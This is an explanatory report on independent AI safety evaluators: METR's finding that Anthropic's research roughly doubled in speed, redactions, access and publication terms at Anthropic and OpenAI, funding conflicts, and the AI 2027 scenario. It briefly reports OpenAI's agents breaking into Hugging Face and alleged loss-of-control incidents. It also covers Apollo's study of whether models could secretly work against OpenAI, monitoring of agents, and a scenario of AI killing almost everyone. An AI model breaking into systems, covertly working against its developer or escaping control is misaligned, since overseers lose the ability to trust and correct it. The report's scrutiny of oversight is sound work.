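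### How fast is Anthropic's research speeding up?

METR's next large assessment, of research speed, was separate from embedded evaluation, although both involved METR staff and Anthropic's internal data in the same autumn. It ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026, starting a month before Amodei proposed embedded evaluators and two months before Anthropic announced that it had admitted any. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who oversees its frontier safety policy, confirmed this in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

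METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of any acceleration came from using AI to do AI research, and whether anything would soon slow it. If AI greatly speeds up the development of better AI, dangerous abilities could appear with little warning.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz) reproduces METR's summary of what it saw at Anthropic, which included test scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and the efficiency of training methods, staff numbers, records of code changes, and internal analyses. METR also held about 15 interviews with important staff on agreed subjects, which excluded the most sensitive topics. Two Anthropic researchers who specialise in measuring the acceleration of AI R&D spent a lot of time helping METR. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld relevant information that it thought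 was too sensitive to share even with METR.

#### The finding

METR concluded in its report of 5 November that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate covers well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a result that somebody can check. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

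The main published evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one score. Anthropic also calculates it for models it hasn't released. METR found that the score rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), so Anthropic had made roughly two years of progress at the old pace in a single year.

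Unreleased models affected this estimate. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic had recently published a figure of 1.7 in the documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model, and METR's figure was higher because it included newer models. The report calls three of them Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and Anthropic finished training them between July and October. Mowshowitz thinks someone who looked only at released models could still argue that ability jumped once, with no lasting change of pace. An outsider without the internal scores would have found that explanation much harder to reject.

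METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It estimated that about 80% of the speed-up came from using AI, though it considered this figure very uncertain. As a rough illustration, if Anthropic's current rate is twice its old one, the estimate would mean that it would have reached only about 1.2 times the old rate without AI.

Anthropic's employees gave much higher estimates of their own productivity. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in informal Slack polls, users of the company's best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. METR treated these polls as very weak evidence, partly because people answered them with little effort. Even accurate answers would not measure the speed of the whole company, because an engineer who writes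 code 12 times faster may still have to wait for a training run to finish.

#### How sure was METR?

Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that the team disagreed internally about the result. METR gave reasons why the estimate might be too high or too low. The index measures tasks that are easy to check, so it could exaggerate progress on messier work, and Anthropic's growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. But some growth rates had recently risen again, and further automation could increase them more.

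METR was even less sure about the future. It saw no convincing evidence that a shortage of compute, data or new ideas would seriously slow progress in the following 12 months, but it had little confidence in this conclusion because its view of these possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information.

The result is somewhat more credible because METR had not expected it, and people find a dramatic result more easily when they are looking for one. In its report, METR calls a marked acceleration surprising, since research usually gets harder as the easy improvements run out. Mowshowitz adds that Greenblatt, who had worked with METR on the Hugging Face investigation, expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year.

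METR also compared the public version of Anthropic's August risk report with the private version and other internal data. It concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", which readers could not have established from the public report alone. In May, METR had already criticised the argument in an earlier Anthropic risk report for overlooking the possibility of substantial acceleration, and by November it had data from inside the company to draw on.

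### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The deleted material included analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR could still publish its general conclusions about risk, which depended on missing evidence, and could say so.

The gaps were hard to describe because a precise description can reveal the secret. METR published a table of the kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss. Its statement on the redactions, which uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reposts in German, says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to interpret it as a whole.

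McCandlish accepted that Anthropic had "redacted a lot" and that this made METR's work harder to check. He said the details of what drove the speed-up were commercially sensitive, and that publishing them could give other developers a "roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR. He thought Anthropic had made the right decision but said it was still weighing the arguments. He added that METR had been free to reach its own conclusions, many of which he shared, and promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the following weeks.

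The argument about the roadmap is good. If Anthropic has found methods that double the speed of AI research, anyone who wants AI progress to slow down should hesitate to publish them. But Anthropic would remove much the same material for commercial reasons, and readers can't tell which reason explains a particular deletion. Whichever reason applies, Anthropic could still show the full report to another evaluator or a government body under the same confidentiality terms. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress should subpoena the full report.

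The published index supports the claim that progress has accelerated, but it provides much less evidence about why, and almost none about whether the acceleration will continue. Readers can't check whether METR misread the evidence on bottlenecks, or confirm that any alarm they feel at the report is justified. METR acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgement more than it considered ideal, and that the report was not transparent about its evidence.

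Anthropic also had mixed interests in this finding, which was worrying for safety but not obviously bad for business. It was preparing to sell shares to the public later that month, and investors may like to hear that a company's models are improving twice as fast as before. The finding is therefore a weaker test of Anthropic's tolerance for criticism than a report of careless security would have been. METR's remark that the August risk report understated the acceleration is a better test, because Anthropic had published that report as an honest account of its risks.

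### Six evaluators at Anthropic

Amodei wrote in a September essay that embedded evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control". OpenAI promised "editorial independence" a few days later. *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express, cites two people familiar with the negotiations that followed, who said that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publication. By 8 October Anthropic had apparently changed its position.

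Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It let evaluators it already knew control their own methods and conclusions, but reserved the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI denied that it wanted to approve the full text of reports. Both companies understandably worried that evaluators would carry secrets to a competitor. Measures under discussion included having company employees watch evaluators work and barring an evaluator from working inside two companies at once.

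METR set out its approach to risk assessment on 14 October. Besides the private interviews, prompt publication and open disclosure of limits mentioned earlier, it said that evaluators who run experiments on unreleased models should ideally have access to code and computing systems comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that this included the code for training a model and the company's simulation tools. The standard is demanding but practical, since a company can compare what it gives an evaluator with what it gives its own researchers.

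Anthropic announced its terms the next day. They divide evaluators into three tiers:

1. Evaluators in the first tier investigate a narrow subject and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, was in this tier and was reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report.
2. Those in the second receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can still require redactions, but the evaluator may dispute them in public.
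3. The third adds access similar to an employee's, with publication rights like those of the second. METR was the only organisation in it.

Anthropic was also working with Faculty, which the consultancy Accenture owns, and talking to other organisations, including Hugging Face. Reuters reported that these partnerships were at an early stage, with narrower access and weaker publication rights than METR had.

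METR's six researchers received company computers, desks and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They could not see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Anthropic withheld the architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies. Clubic reports that Anthropic generally tries to share such details, after internal approval, when they are important to an assessment.

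METR could publish its views on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic could not veto them. Anthropic could demand redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance. METR could describe those redactions and say whether it thought they were justified, without revealing the redacted information (Infobae, *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado*, 2026).

These terms look much better than those of the research-speed assessment, in which Anthropic could remove anything non-public. The two arrangements overlapped for two weeks in October. Clubic reports that Anthropic and METR kept the embedded team apart even from METR researchers who worked with the company on other projects, so the team could not simply pass on what it saw.

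It's less clear whether the new terms would have preserved the evidence missing from the November report. Anthropic gives details about training and compute as examples of commercially sensitive information. If the fixed categories include such details, the embedded team could lose much the same evidence as the earlier project did. Only reports that test the categories will show how narrow they are in practice.

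### OpenAI's agreements of 16 November

Altman promised in September that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" at OpenAI. On 16 November the company announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire for what it called a first phase. It said evaluators would receive some of the resources its own researchers use, depending on the assessment. These could include source code, training data, monitoring systems and checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training).

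OpenAI planned two assessments with METR. In the first, METR looks for misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. METR can test checkpoints from that run and read transcripts of the model's attempts at tasks and the monitoring systems' records. It sets its own priorities, but only within that run and the agreed access. The second would test OpenAI's monitoring of its agents, but the two organisations had reached only a preliminary agreement on it.

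The other three organisations work under different terms. A team of six at Apollo has four months to investigate whether models could secretly work against OpenAI and whether anyone would notice. OpenAI can withhold information from the team for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. Transluce has access only to models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, so Mowshowitz thinks its project looks like contract work.

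#### Does this meet Altman's pledge?

OpenAI has so far not given outside evaluators the access an employee would normally have, such as reading internal messages and talking to colleagues without approval. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the evaluators could use OpenAI's Slack and that only two of them seemed to be allowed to talk to staff. Korbak called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly.

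Some of the critics have interests of their own. Korbak was in a public dispute with OpenAI over his dismissal, and the parent company of Mother Jones is suing OpenAI over copyright. But the strongest evidence is a footnote in OpenAI's own announcement, where the company acknowledges that METR's assessment will be "less expansive" than the one METR proposed in October. Mowshowitz also concludes that the programme falls short of the pledge, though he is glad it exists and thinks OpenAI chose credible partners.

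OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. Evaluators can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. The announcement didn't mention Altman's earlier promise. It cited the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the voluntary agreement that President Trump and AI executives had signed in September. The accord calls for independent assessment but doesn't specify how it should work, so OpenAI can plausibly claim to have honoured it.

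The terms on publication are better than those on access. Evaluators can publish after OpenAI has removed confidential information. Under Apollo's agreement, OpenAI may not demand a cut simply because a finding is unfavourable. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something Apollo heard from an employee, Apollo can report the refusal, so readers will at least know that something is missing. The companies promised less for the Frontier Risk Report, in which METR left some cuts unmentioned.

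### The terms compared

| Stage | What METR could see | Who could block or cut publication | Who could withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early pilots on GPT-4 and Claude | Models, but without the access a proper evaluation needs | The companies, under confidentiality agreements | The companies, which had made no lasting commitment on access |
| Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | The best internal models at four companies, with raw reasoning, and facts about their internal use | No veto; each company could redact non-public facts about itself | Each company, silently, until it approved the use of its information |
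| Research speed at Anthropic, November 2026 | Internal scores, training figures and about 15 interviews, minus a few items Anthropic thought too sensitive | No veto on conclusions; Anthropic could redact anything non-public | No law obliged Anthropic to take part |
| Embedded at Anthropic, from October 2026 | Roughly what Anthropic's risk staff see, except customer data, privileged material and architecture | No veto; redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, which METR may dispute | No law obliges Anthropic to continue |
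| Embedded at OpenAI, agreed November 2026 | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from one training run; a second assessment not yet final | OpenAI may redact confidential information | No law obliges OpenAI to continue |

METR has generally gained deeper access and more freedom to publish, but deeper access has not always come with more freedom to publish. Its work on research speed gave it far more information about one company than the Frontier Risk Report did, but readers saw less of the important evidence. This is probably because the more useful an internal document is for judging risk, the more likely it is to help a competitor.

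### Does the evaluator need the company more?

A commenter on the summary of the Frontier Risk Report argues that the "evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation". If this is right, METR's criticism should soften as its access grows, because METR will have more to lose.

METR can't examine an unreleased model without the company's permission, and has admitted that its need for good relations with companies influenced its choices. Companies also choose their evaluators and can usually find others. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", whether or not anyone tells them so.

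OpenAI badly needed a credible outside investigation after its agents broke into Hugging Face, but it first offered METR and Redwood Research only two days on site. The researchers eventually got six days over three visits, and they received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps. They had so much material that they delegated a lot of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

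OpenAI then redacted non-public information, and the two organisations changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their report in response to its comments. They said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed and stood by their findings. But they admitted that their decisions were affected by the risk of deterring other developers from inviting outsiders after a serious incident. An evaluator can therefore soften a report about one company to protect its future access to others.

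But METR depends less on any single company than the claim implies. It works with several, takes no payment from them for this work, and can test released models without their help. METR's *Featured Research* separates assessments done in partnership with a company from those done without company involvement. If Anthropic cut off its access, METR would lose valuable information but still have plenty of work. It would be in serious trouble only if all the companies did the same.

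The companies' need for evaluators also grew quickly in the autumn of 2026. Amodei and Altman had made public promises, and more than 200 researchers had signed a letter demanding independent control of findings and protection from retaliation. Anthropic was about to sell shares. If Reuters' account is accurate, Anthropic went from seeking strict editorial control to giving up its veto over METR within ten days, though no law required it to. METR was probably in a stronger position than at any time since the GPT-4 pilots.

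Yet public pressure doesn't explain everything, because OpenAI was under at least as much of it as Anthropic and still offered METR less. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in the same week as the company's November announcement, alleging 80 incidents that showed a loss of control over its systems. Dividing the work among four organisations probably helped OpenAI, because it can replace any one of them without ending the programme, and none of them sees the whole company.

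The claim is therefore right about METR's early years and still mostly right about OpenAI, but it's too simple for Anthropic after October. A company that has promised independent scrutiny can do without a particular evaluator only if it finds an equally credible replacement. Few organisations have METR's experience, so Anthropic would find METR hard to replace.

Dependence also seems to affect some parts of METR's work more than others. METR has twice said publicly that Anthropic's risk reports were inadequate in important respects, which a timid evaluator would have avoided. It admits to concessions on tone, comparisons between companies and which redactions to contest, all of which outsiders would struggle to detect if METR didn't disclose them. Its new right to dispute Anthropic's redactions in public should help, but only if METR is willing to use it when doing so could damage the relationship.

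## Who pays for these organisations?

METR's researchers at Anthropic use the company's desks and computers, but METR's donors pay their salaries. Some of those donors have links to Anthropic's investors. An outside organisation can therefore refuse all funding from an AI company and still have reasons to want that company to succeed.

There are four kinds of dependence. An AI company may pay the organisation, or let it use models for free. The organisation's donors may own part of an AI company or hold strong beliefs about AI. Its staff may own shares in an AI company or hope to work for one later. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) cites research on financial auditing which found that such incentives push auditors towards conclusions that suit the management. Companies pay their auditors, so this evidence is more relevant to payment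 than to donors.

| Organisation | Main sources of money | Payment from AI companies | Gifts from AI company staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Foundations, pooled funds and individuals, with a little government money | Refuses it, but uses many free tokens | Refuses them |
| AVERI | Foundations, individuals, investors and an AI insurance company | Refuses cash from companies and their executives | Accepts them from non-executives |
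| AI Futures Project | Survival and Flourishing Fund and one large donor | Lists none among its main sources | States no rule in its funding summary |
| Accenture | Commercial clients | Anthropic pays it for embedded evaluation | A commercial firm, so it does not rely on gifts |

### Anthropic pays Accenture

None of the three founder organisations takes a fee from an AI company, so the best example of an AI company paying for evaluation is a consulting firm, Accenture. On 18 September 2026, Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with Faculty leading the work. Anthropic said each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work. Each will spend its own money, and Anthropic separately pays Accenture for the evaluation.

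Anthropic and Accenture were already in business together. In December 2025 Anthropic (2025) announced a joint business group to get other businesses to adopt Claude. Accenture would build a dedicated practice around Claude, and about 30,000 of its staff would be trained to use it. If Faculty concluded that Claude was unsafe, another part of Accenture could lose a good deal of work. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that neither company mentioned this potential conflict in its press release. Anthropic did not answer NPR's questions, and Accenture referred NPR to the press releases.

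Koivula and Tlaie cite Arthur Andersen as a cautionary example. It earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing Enron's accounts, and it ignored signs of fraud. Andersen was huge, and Enron supplied less than 1% of its revenue, but the partners who handled the account still had a lot to lose. Accenture's size might not protect it either, even though it could easily survive losing Anthropic as a partner. After Enron collapsed, Congress banned auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, but AI evaluators face no similar ban.

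On the day of Anthropic's announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed an open letter asking for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* quotes their minimum conditions:

- Frontier AI companies should not own or govern the evaluator.
- The evaluator should have no other significant commercial business with them.
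- It should accept no payment or other reward that depends on its findings.

The joint business group seems to break the condition on other business. Anthropic's direct payment doesn't clearly break any of the conditions, because the signatories objected only to rewards that depend on the findings. This distinction is weak in practice, because a client who agrees to pay the same fee whatever the evaluator concludes can still decide not to renew the contract.

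Anthropic defends paying Accenture on the grounds that the work is important and urgent. It wants pooled or government funding in the long term. Until then, it plans to use different funding arrangements with different evaluators, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, ACN To Invest $1B Each In Frontier AI Evaluation*. The partnership is not exclusive, so Accenture can do similar work for other developers. This is a reasonable answer on payment, since nobody has yet set up a better system, but it doesn't address the business group.

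So far, the evaluator that Anthropic pays has had weaker publication rights than METR, which it doesn't pay. But refusing payment doesn't give an evaluator full control. When METR evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 in September under an unpaid agreement, Anthropic could review and edit the summary, though METR approved the final text (Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*).

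When AVERI launched, it planned to leave audits to others, but by August 2026 it had worked on one involving Google DeepMind. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that when someone asked Brundage on X whether DeepMind had paid, he replied that AVERI took no compensation for the work. He also pointed to AVERI's policy of refusing cash from frontier AI companies and their executives. That policy doesn't by itself exclude help in kind, such as free credits for using a company's models.

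### Free tokens and unreleased models

METR accepts help in kind from AI companies. They bill the use of their models by the token, a short piece of text, and give METR a significant number of tokens for free. METR uses these for its evaluations and for research and engineering more generally, so the companies are subsidising some of its ordinary running costs.

METR acknowledged, in a disclosure quoted by NPR, that free computing and its work with non-public models "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies". This is a real conflict of interest, but its two sources call for different remedies. Tokens for released models are for sale, so METR could buy them with donors' money. It could at least publish what its free tokens would have cost, so readers could compare the subsidy with its budget.

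Unreleased models are not for sale, so evaluators depend on AI companies for access and testing time, whatever their budget. SecureBio, the biosecurity nonprofit, agreed with OpenAI on a five-business-day test of GPT-6 Astra before its release. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. SecureBio narrowed its assessment and got four days. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often hear only 10 to 14 days before a public release that they can test a model.

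Kokotajlo told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and that evaluators can only decide which terms are beneath their dignity. He wants laws that require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be. His own organisation has less need to accept the companies' terms, because it can write forecasts and scenarios without testing unreleased models.

### The donors and the rules on gifts

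METR has become rich by the standards of the field. On 14 August 2026, it reported that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* doubles this to an annualised $142 million, which is misleading because it assumes that METR will keep raising money at the same pace. Donors also often spread a commitment over several years, so the $71 million is not an annual budget either.

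METR needs a lot of money because it competes with AI companies for staff. In an earlier fundraising post, METR said that hiring was the main limit on its research, and that hiring depended partly on fundraising because pay at the companies was soaring. This supports the expectation that money would matter more to AI evaluators than to the scientists on the fine-particle panel, who worked unpaid.

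The Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED, gave METR its first large institutional support. METR's other donors include the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, the Sijbrandij Foundation, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and pooled funds such as Longview Philanthropy's. METR also lists the UK's AI Security Institute as a supporter, and a contract with the European AI Office provides a small part of its income.

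METR's *Why donate?* attributes the organisation's independence to "a wide range of independent donors". The list of donors is long, but it doesn't show how much each one gave. If one of them had promised half of the $71 million, METR would depend heavily on that donor, however many others there were.

METR has also tightened its rule on gifts from people who work at AI companies. In the fundraising post, it was open to donations from individual employees if they weren't senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half of its funding. It now refuses any donation made or directed by an employee of a frontier AI company. Directed donations include gifts from funds that hold a donor's money and follow the donor's advice, which wealthy people often use.

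The new rule may cost METR large donations. Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away most of their wealth, and many of its employees will become rich if its share sale goes well. Some of them might want to pay for outside scrutiny, but METR will have to turn them down while they work at the company. The rule's published wording doesn't mention former employees, who may still own shares.

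AVERI's rule resembles METR's old one. Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, reported that by January AVERI had raised $7.5 million towards a goal of $13 million. That goal is roughly $460,000 a year for each of its 14 planned staff, including all other costs. The donors included current and former employees of frontier AI companies, but no executives. Brundage said these people "know where the bodies are buried" and would like more accountability.

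He may well be right about their motives, since an employee who wanted to protect the company would have little reason to support compulsory audits. A small gift from an engineer also gives the employer no control over AVERI. But a policy maker who hears that AVERI is independent of the companies would probably want to know that company employees helped fund it, and how much they gave.

Two other AVERI donors would benefit if AI audits became normal. The AI Underwriting Company sells insurance for AI and writes standards that auditors could check. Fathom is a nonprofit that has pushed for laws to establish independent verification organisations. AVERI's donors therefore give it more reason to exaggerate the value of audits than to go easy on a particular company.

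The AI Futures Project gets most of its money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and one major individual donor. Its funding summary doesn't name the donor, so readers can't tell whether that person owns shares in an AI company. A team of seven costs little to run, but losing either source would presumably hurt the project. Its funding is probably the most concentrated of the three organisations.

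### Funders with money in Anthropic

Several of these funders have connections to Anthropic's early investors. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led the company's first large funding round in 2021. He is also the main source of the money that the Survival and Flourishing Fund helps distribute, some of which has gone to METR and the AI Futures Project. Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive who co-founded Schmidt Sciences, and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, took part in the same round. Moskovitz's foundation, Good Ventures, is the main partner of the grantmaker Coefficient Giving. Jane Street bought Anthropic shares later. Each of the three organisations has at least one funder with such a link, although some of these investors may have since sold or given away their shares.

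In September 2026, two days after Amodei proposed embedded evaluators, the Substack writer Kevin Bass argued on X that METR depends on Anthropic's success, because Good Ventures holds more than $7 billion of Anthropic's stock and funds the whole network of organisations around METR (Bass, 2026). If Anthropic failed, he wrote, many of METR's funders would fail too. He concluded that METR is in effect "on Anthropic's payroll" and called for a congressional investigation. The post had nearly 5 million views when Protos covered it. Protos did not check whether the claims were true.

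Part of the accusation is accurate. Moskovitz confirmed that his foundation holds Anthropic shares, and said that he gets no personal benefit from them. Bass's figure of over $7 billion is less certain because he treats a maximum as the actual value. Forbes estimated that the donated stake was at most 0.8% of Anthropic, which would have been worth about $7.7 billion at the company's May valuation of $965 billion. Bass also claims that the shares make up most of Good Ventures' portfolio, but this can't be confirmed from its latest available tax filing, which shows assets of $10.1 billion but doesn't list Anthropic by name.

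The link to METR is the weakest part of Bass's argument, because he doesn't show that METR depends on Moskovitz's money. METR's list of supporters includes neither Good Ventures nor Coefficient Giving, though some of his money could still reach METR through a pooled fund or through one of the "many others" METR thanks without naming. Bass's argument fits AVERI better, because Coefficient Giving is one of AVERI's named funders.

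Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, replied that the shares did not go to his organisation, which is legally separate from Good Ventures. This is correct, but Good Ventures' wealth still affects how much Coefficient Giving can recommend giving away. A commenter also pointed out that Coefficient Giving's co-founder, Holden Karnofsky, is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario Amodei's sister.

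Even when the money does reach an evaluator, the financial incentive is indirect. The evaluator would lose funding only if a critical report reduced Anthropic's value enough to shrink the foundation, and the foundation then cut that evaluator's grant. A company that pays an evaluator directly can decline to renew the contract. METR has also published two criticisms of Anthropic's risk reports, which weakens the claim that it can't risk hurting the company. Sacks and other critics are still right to ask about the ties, and METR could answer much of the criticism by publishing the size of its largest gifts.

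### Do shared funders produce shared conclusions?

Bass also claims the same money pays for both warnings about AI and the organisations that offer to deal with the danger. His example is the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which supports reporting on AI. Coefficient Giving has given it $3.7 million in two awards. Tarbell acknowledges Coefficient supplied most of its funding as of 2025, but says donors have no control over its journalism.

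METR makes a similar claim about its autonomy over research methods. Both claims may be true without answering the criticism, because a funder who believes that advanced AI could be catastrophic will naturally support people who already take that possibility seriously. Funders can therefore influence which conclusions get published without changing any report. This makes agreement between organisations weaker evidence when they share funders, much as it is when their staff share former employers.

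Researchers may also reach a conclusion independently and then apply to the few funders who find it plausible. DAIR, which began with money from the Ford, MacArthur and Rockefeller foundations among others, concentrates on the harms AI is already doing. Its funders and its conclusions both differ from METR's. We would expect this pattern whether funders change what researchers think or only choose whom to support.

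Donors' beliefs seem a more likely source of bias here than their shares. Tallinn signed a 2023 open letter asking AI companies to pause the training of their most powerful systems for six months, although he had invested in one of those companies. A finding that the risks are small might disappoint a donor like this, even if it raised the value of his shares. So METR may face some pressure from donors to be alarming about AI in general, and some from companies to be gentle about each company. The two pressures affect different claims, so they don't cancel out.

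METR has published at least one result that doesn't support alarm about AI. In its randomised trial, experienced open-source programmers consistently overestimated how much AI tools helped them. One study can't rule out bias in METR's choice of questions, but an organisation that only wanted to please donors frightened of AI would have had little reason to publish it.

The earlier rival bodies handled their dependence on patrons in several ways. Crowdfunding made it hard to accuse the Climate Council of serving one rich backer, but it relied on a public that already admired the commissioners. Crowdfunding raised much less for Independent SAGE and brought in an activist partner that hurt its reputation. Nutt's committee began with a single patron and later took money from cannabis companies. The Union of Concerned Scientists hosted the fine-particle panel, reducing its costs without taking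 over its work. The Vaccine Integrity Project had a university host but still needed a foundation's money. AI evaluators could copy some of these arrangements, but small donors will struggle to fund salaries that match OpenAI's.

### Shares, friends and future jobs

Staff may have a bigger personal stake in an AI company than any donor does. Koivula and Tlaie point out that some people with the skills to be assessors may come from AI companies, and that they usually can't sell their shares in the company for some time. An assessor in this position could lose a large part of their savings if their report caused a scandal.

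In a summary of its conflict policy, METR promises to reduce conflicts of interest where possible and to disclose the rest in the relevant reports. It says it weighs "required skills and potential bias" when assigning staff to projects. METR can therefore use its own judgement about the personal ties it has disclosed, some of which involved people who worked directly on the evaluation in question.

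The summary doesn't mention shares. A fixed rule would be better than judgement for these, because assessors can sell shares much more easily than they can end friendships. METR could ask assessors to sell any shares in a company before they evaluate it, and disclose any case in which they can't. Once Anthropic's shares trade publicly, most former employees should be able to comply after any waiting period. The rule would matter for recruits such as Benton, whether or not he has kept any shares.

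Kokotajlo's case shows that people who own shares don't always argue for their own financial interests. If OpenAI let him keep his vested equity, as it promised in 2024, he may profit from the company's growth, but his public statements so far have favoured slowing its race towards superintelligence. Readers of the project's forecasts should still know whether its staff own shares in the companies they write about.

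Conflicts of interest over future jobs are harder to regulate. An evaluator who hopes to join Anthropic next year has a reason to speak well of it now, and the company can offer far more than METR. Koivula and Tlaie compare this to regulators who move to the firms they used to oversee. It would help to require a waiting period before evaluators could join a company they had assessed, but this would also make it harder for METR to hire people who might want to return to industry.

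Robin Bloomfield, who founded the British safety consultancy Adelard and has worked on nuclear safety, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have had contact with the companies. He is surely right while the field consists of a few dozen organisations. Academics and government agencies could take on more evaluations, as Anka Reuel of Stanford suggested in the same report. These evaluators would have different employers and sources of income, even if they knew some of the same people.

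### Pooled and public money

Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that evaluators need "a viable business model" (*AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, 2026). Donors can support METR for some years, but they can stop at any time. Accenture's planned investment of at least $1 billion is about 14 times what METR raised in its best six months, so firms that AI companies also hire for other work could come to dominate the field.

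An older industry shared the cost of safety inspection among its members. In 1865, a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery and killed one person. According to Koivula and Tlaie, more than 20 entrepreneurs then founded an association to inspect and insure boilers, which became the first TÜV in Germany's system of independent safety inspection. Because the members fund the inspector jointly, it can fail one member's boiler without losing all its income.

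There are far fewer frontier AI companies than there were German boiler owners. If four or five of them paid into a voluntary fund, each would supply a large share of the money, and any one of them could cause serious trouble by leaving. A compulsory levy would avoid this, particularly if somebody other than the companies chose the evaluators. Direct government funding would also avoid it, but the EPA's treatment of its particle panel shows that governments, too, drop experts whose advice they dislike.

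None of these arrangements would by itself give an evaluator more access. With a guaranteed income, SecureBio could have afforded a full 20-day assessment of Astra, but OpenAI would still have decided how many days the evaluator got.

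## How credible are their forecasts and measurements?

An organisation with awkward funding can still publish accurate work, so the work needs checking separately from the funding. A forecast is right if events match it, and checkable if outsiders can tell whether it came true and how the forecaster reached it. People may trust forecasters for either reason, or simply because they used to work at OpenAI. Vague forecasters can keep the public's trust for years because nobody can prove them wrong. Critics can test a forecast more easily when the forecaster publishes dates and code.

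The AI Futures Project mostly forecasts and METR mostly measures, but each uses the other's work. The project has called METR's time horizon "the best benchmark currently available" for extrapolating to very capable AI, according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*. METR's *February 2026 progress report* mentions that a METR researcher had published a simplified version of the project's model of AI timelines. This overlap, like their shared funders, is a reason not to count a warning from both as two independent opinions.

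### How the authors built AI 2027

Kokotajlo and four co-authors published *AI 2027* in April 2025. In its scenario, a fictional company called OpenBrain uses AI agents to automate its programming in early 2027 and then its research, and has superintelligent systems by the end of the year. The scenario has two endings, one in which these systems kill almost everyone and one in which the company slows down in time to keep control.

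The authors wrote the scenario one period at a time, starting with events up to mid-2025 and asking what would probably follow, until they reached an ending. They then scrapped that draft and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which players take the roles of companies and governments, and on comments from more than 100 people. Supporting papers explain their forecasts of computing power, security and the date when AI could replace human programmers.

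A scenario as detailed as *AI 2027* is unlikely to come true in full. If a story has 20 steps and each has a 90% chance of following from the last, the chance of the whole story coming true is about 12%. Kokotajlo's median for AGI, the year by which he thought it had a 50% chance of arriving, was 2028 at the time, and some of his co-authors expected it later. Many readers mistook 2027 for the central estimate, partly because of the title.

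The scenario is easier to check than most warnings about AI because it gives test scores, revenues and other figures for particular dates.

### What "65% of the predicted pace" means

In February 2026 the authors graded the scenario's predictions for 2025. They estimated that progress on the numerical predictions was about 65% as fast as predicted, and judged that most of the other predictions were roughly on schedule.

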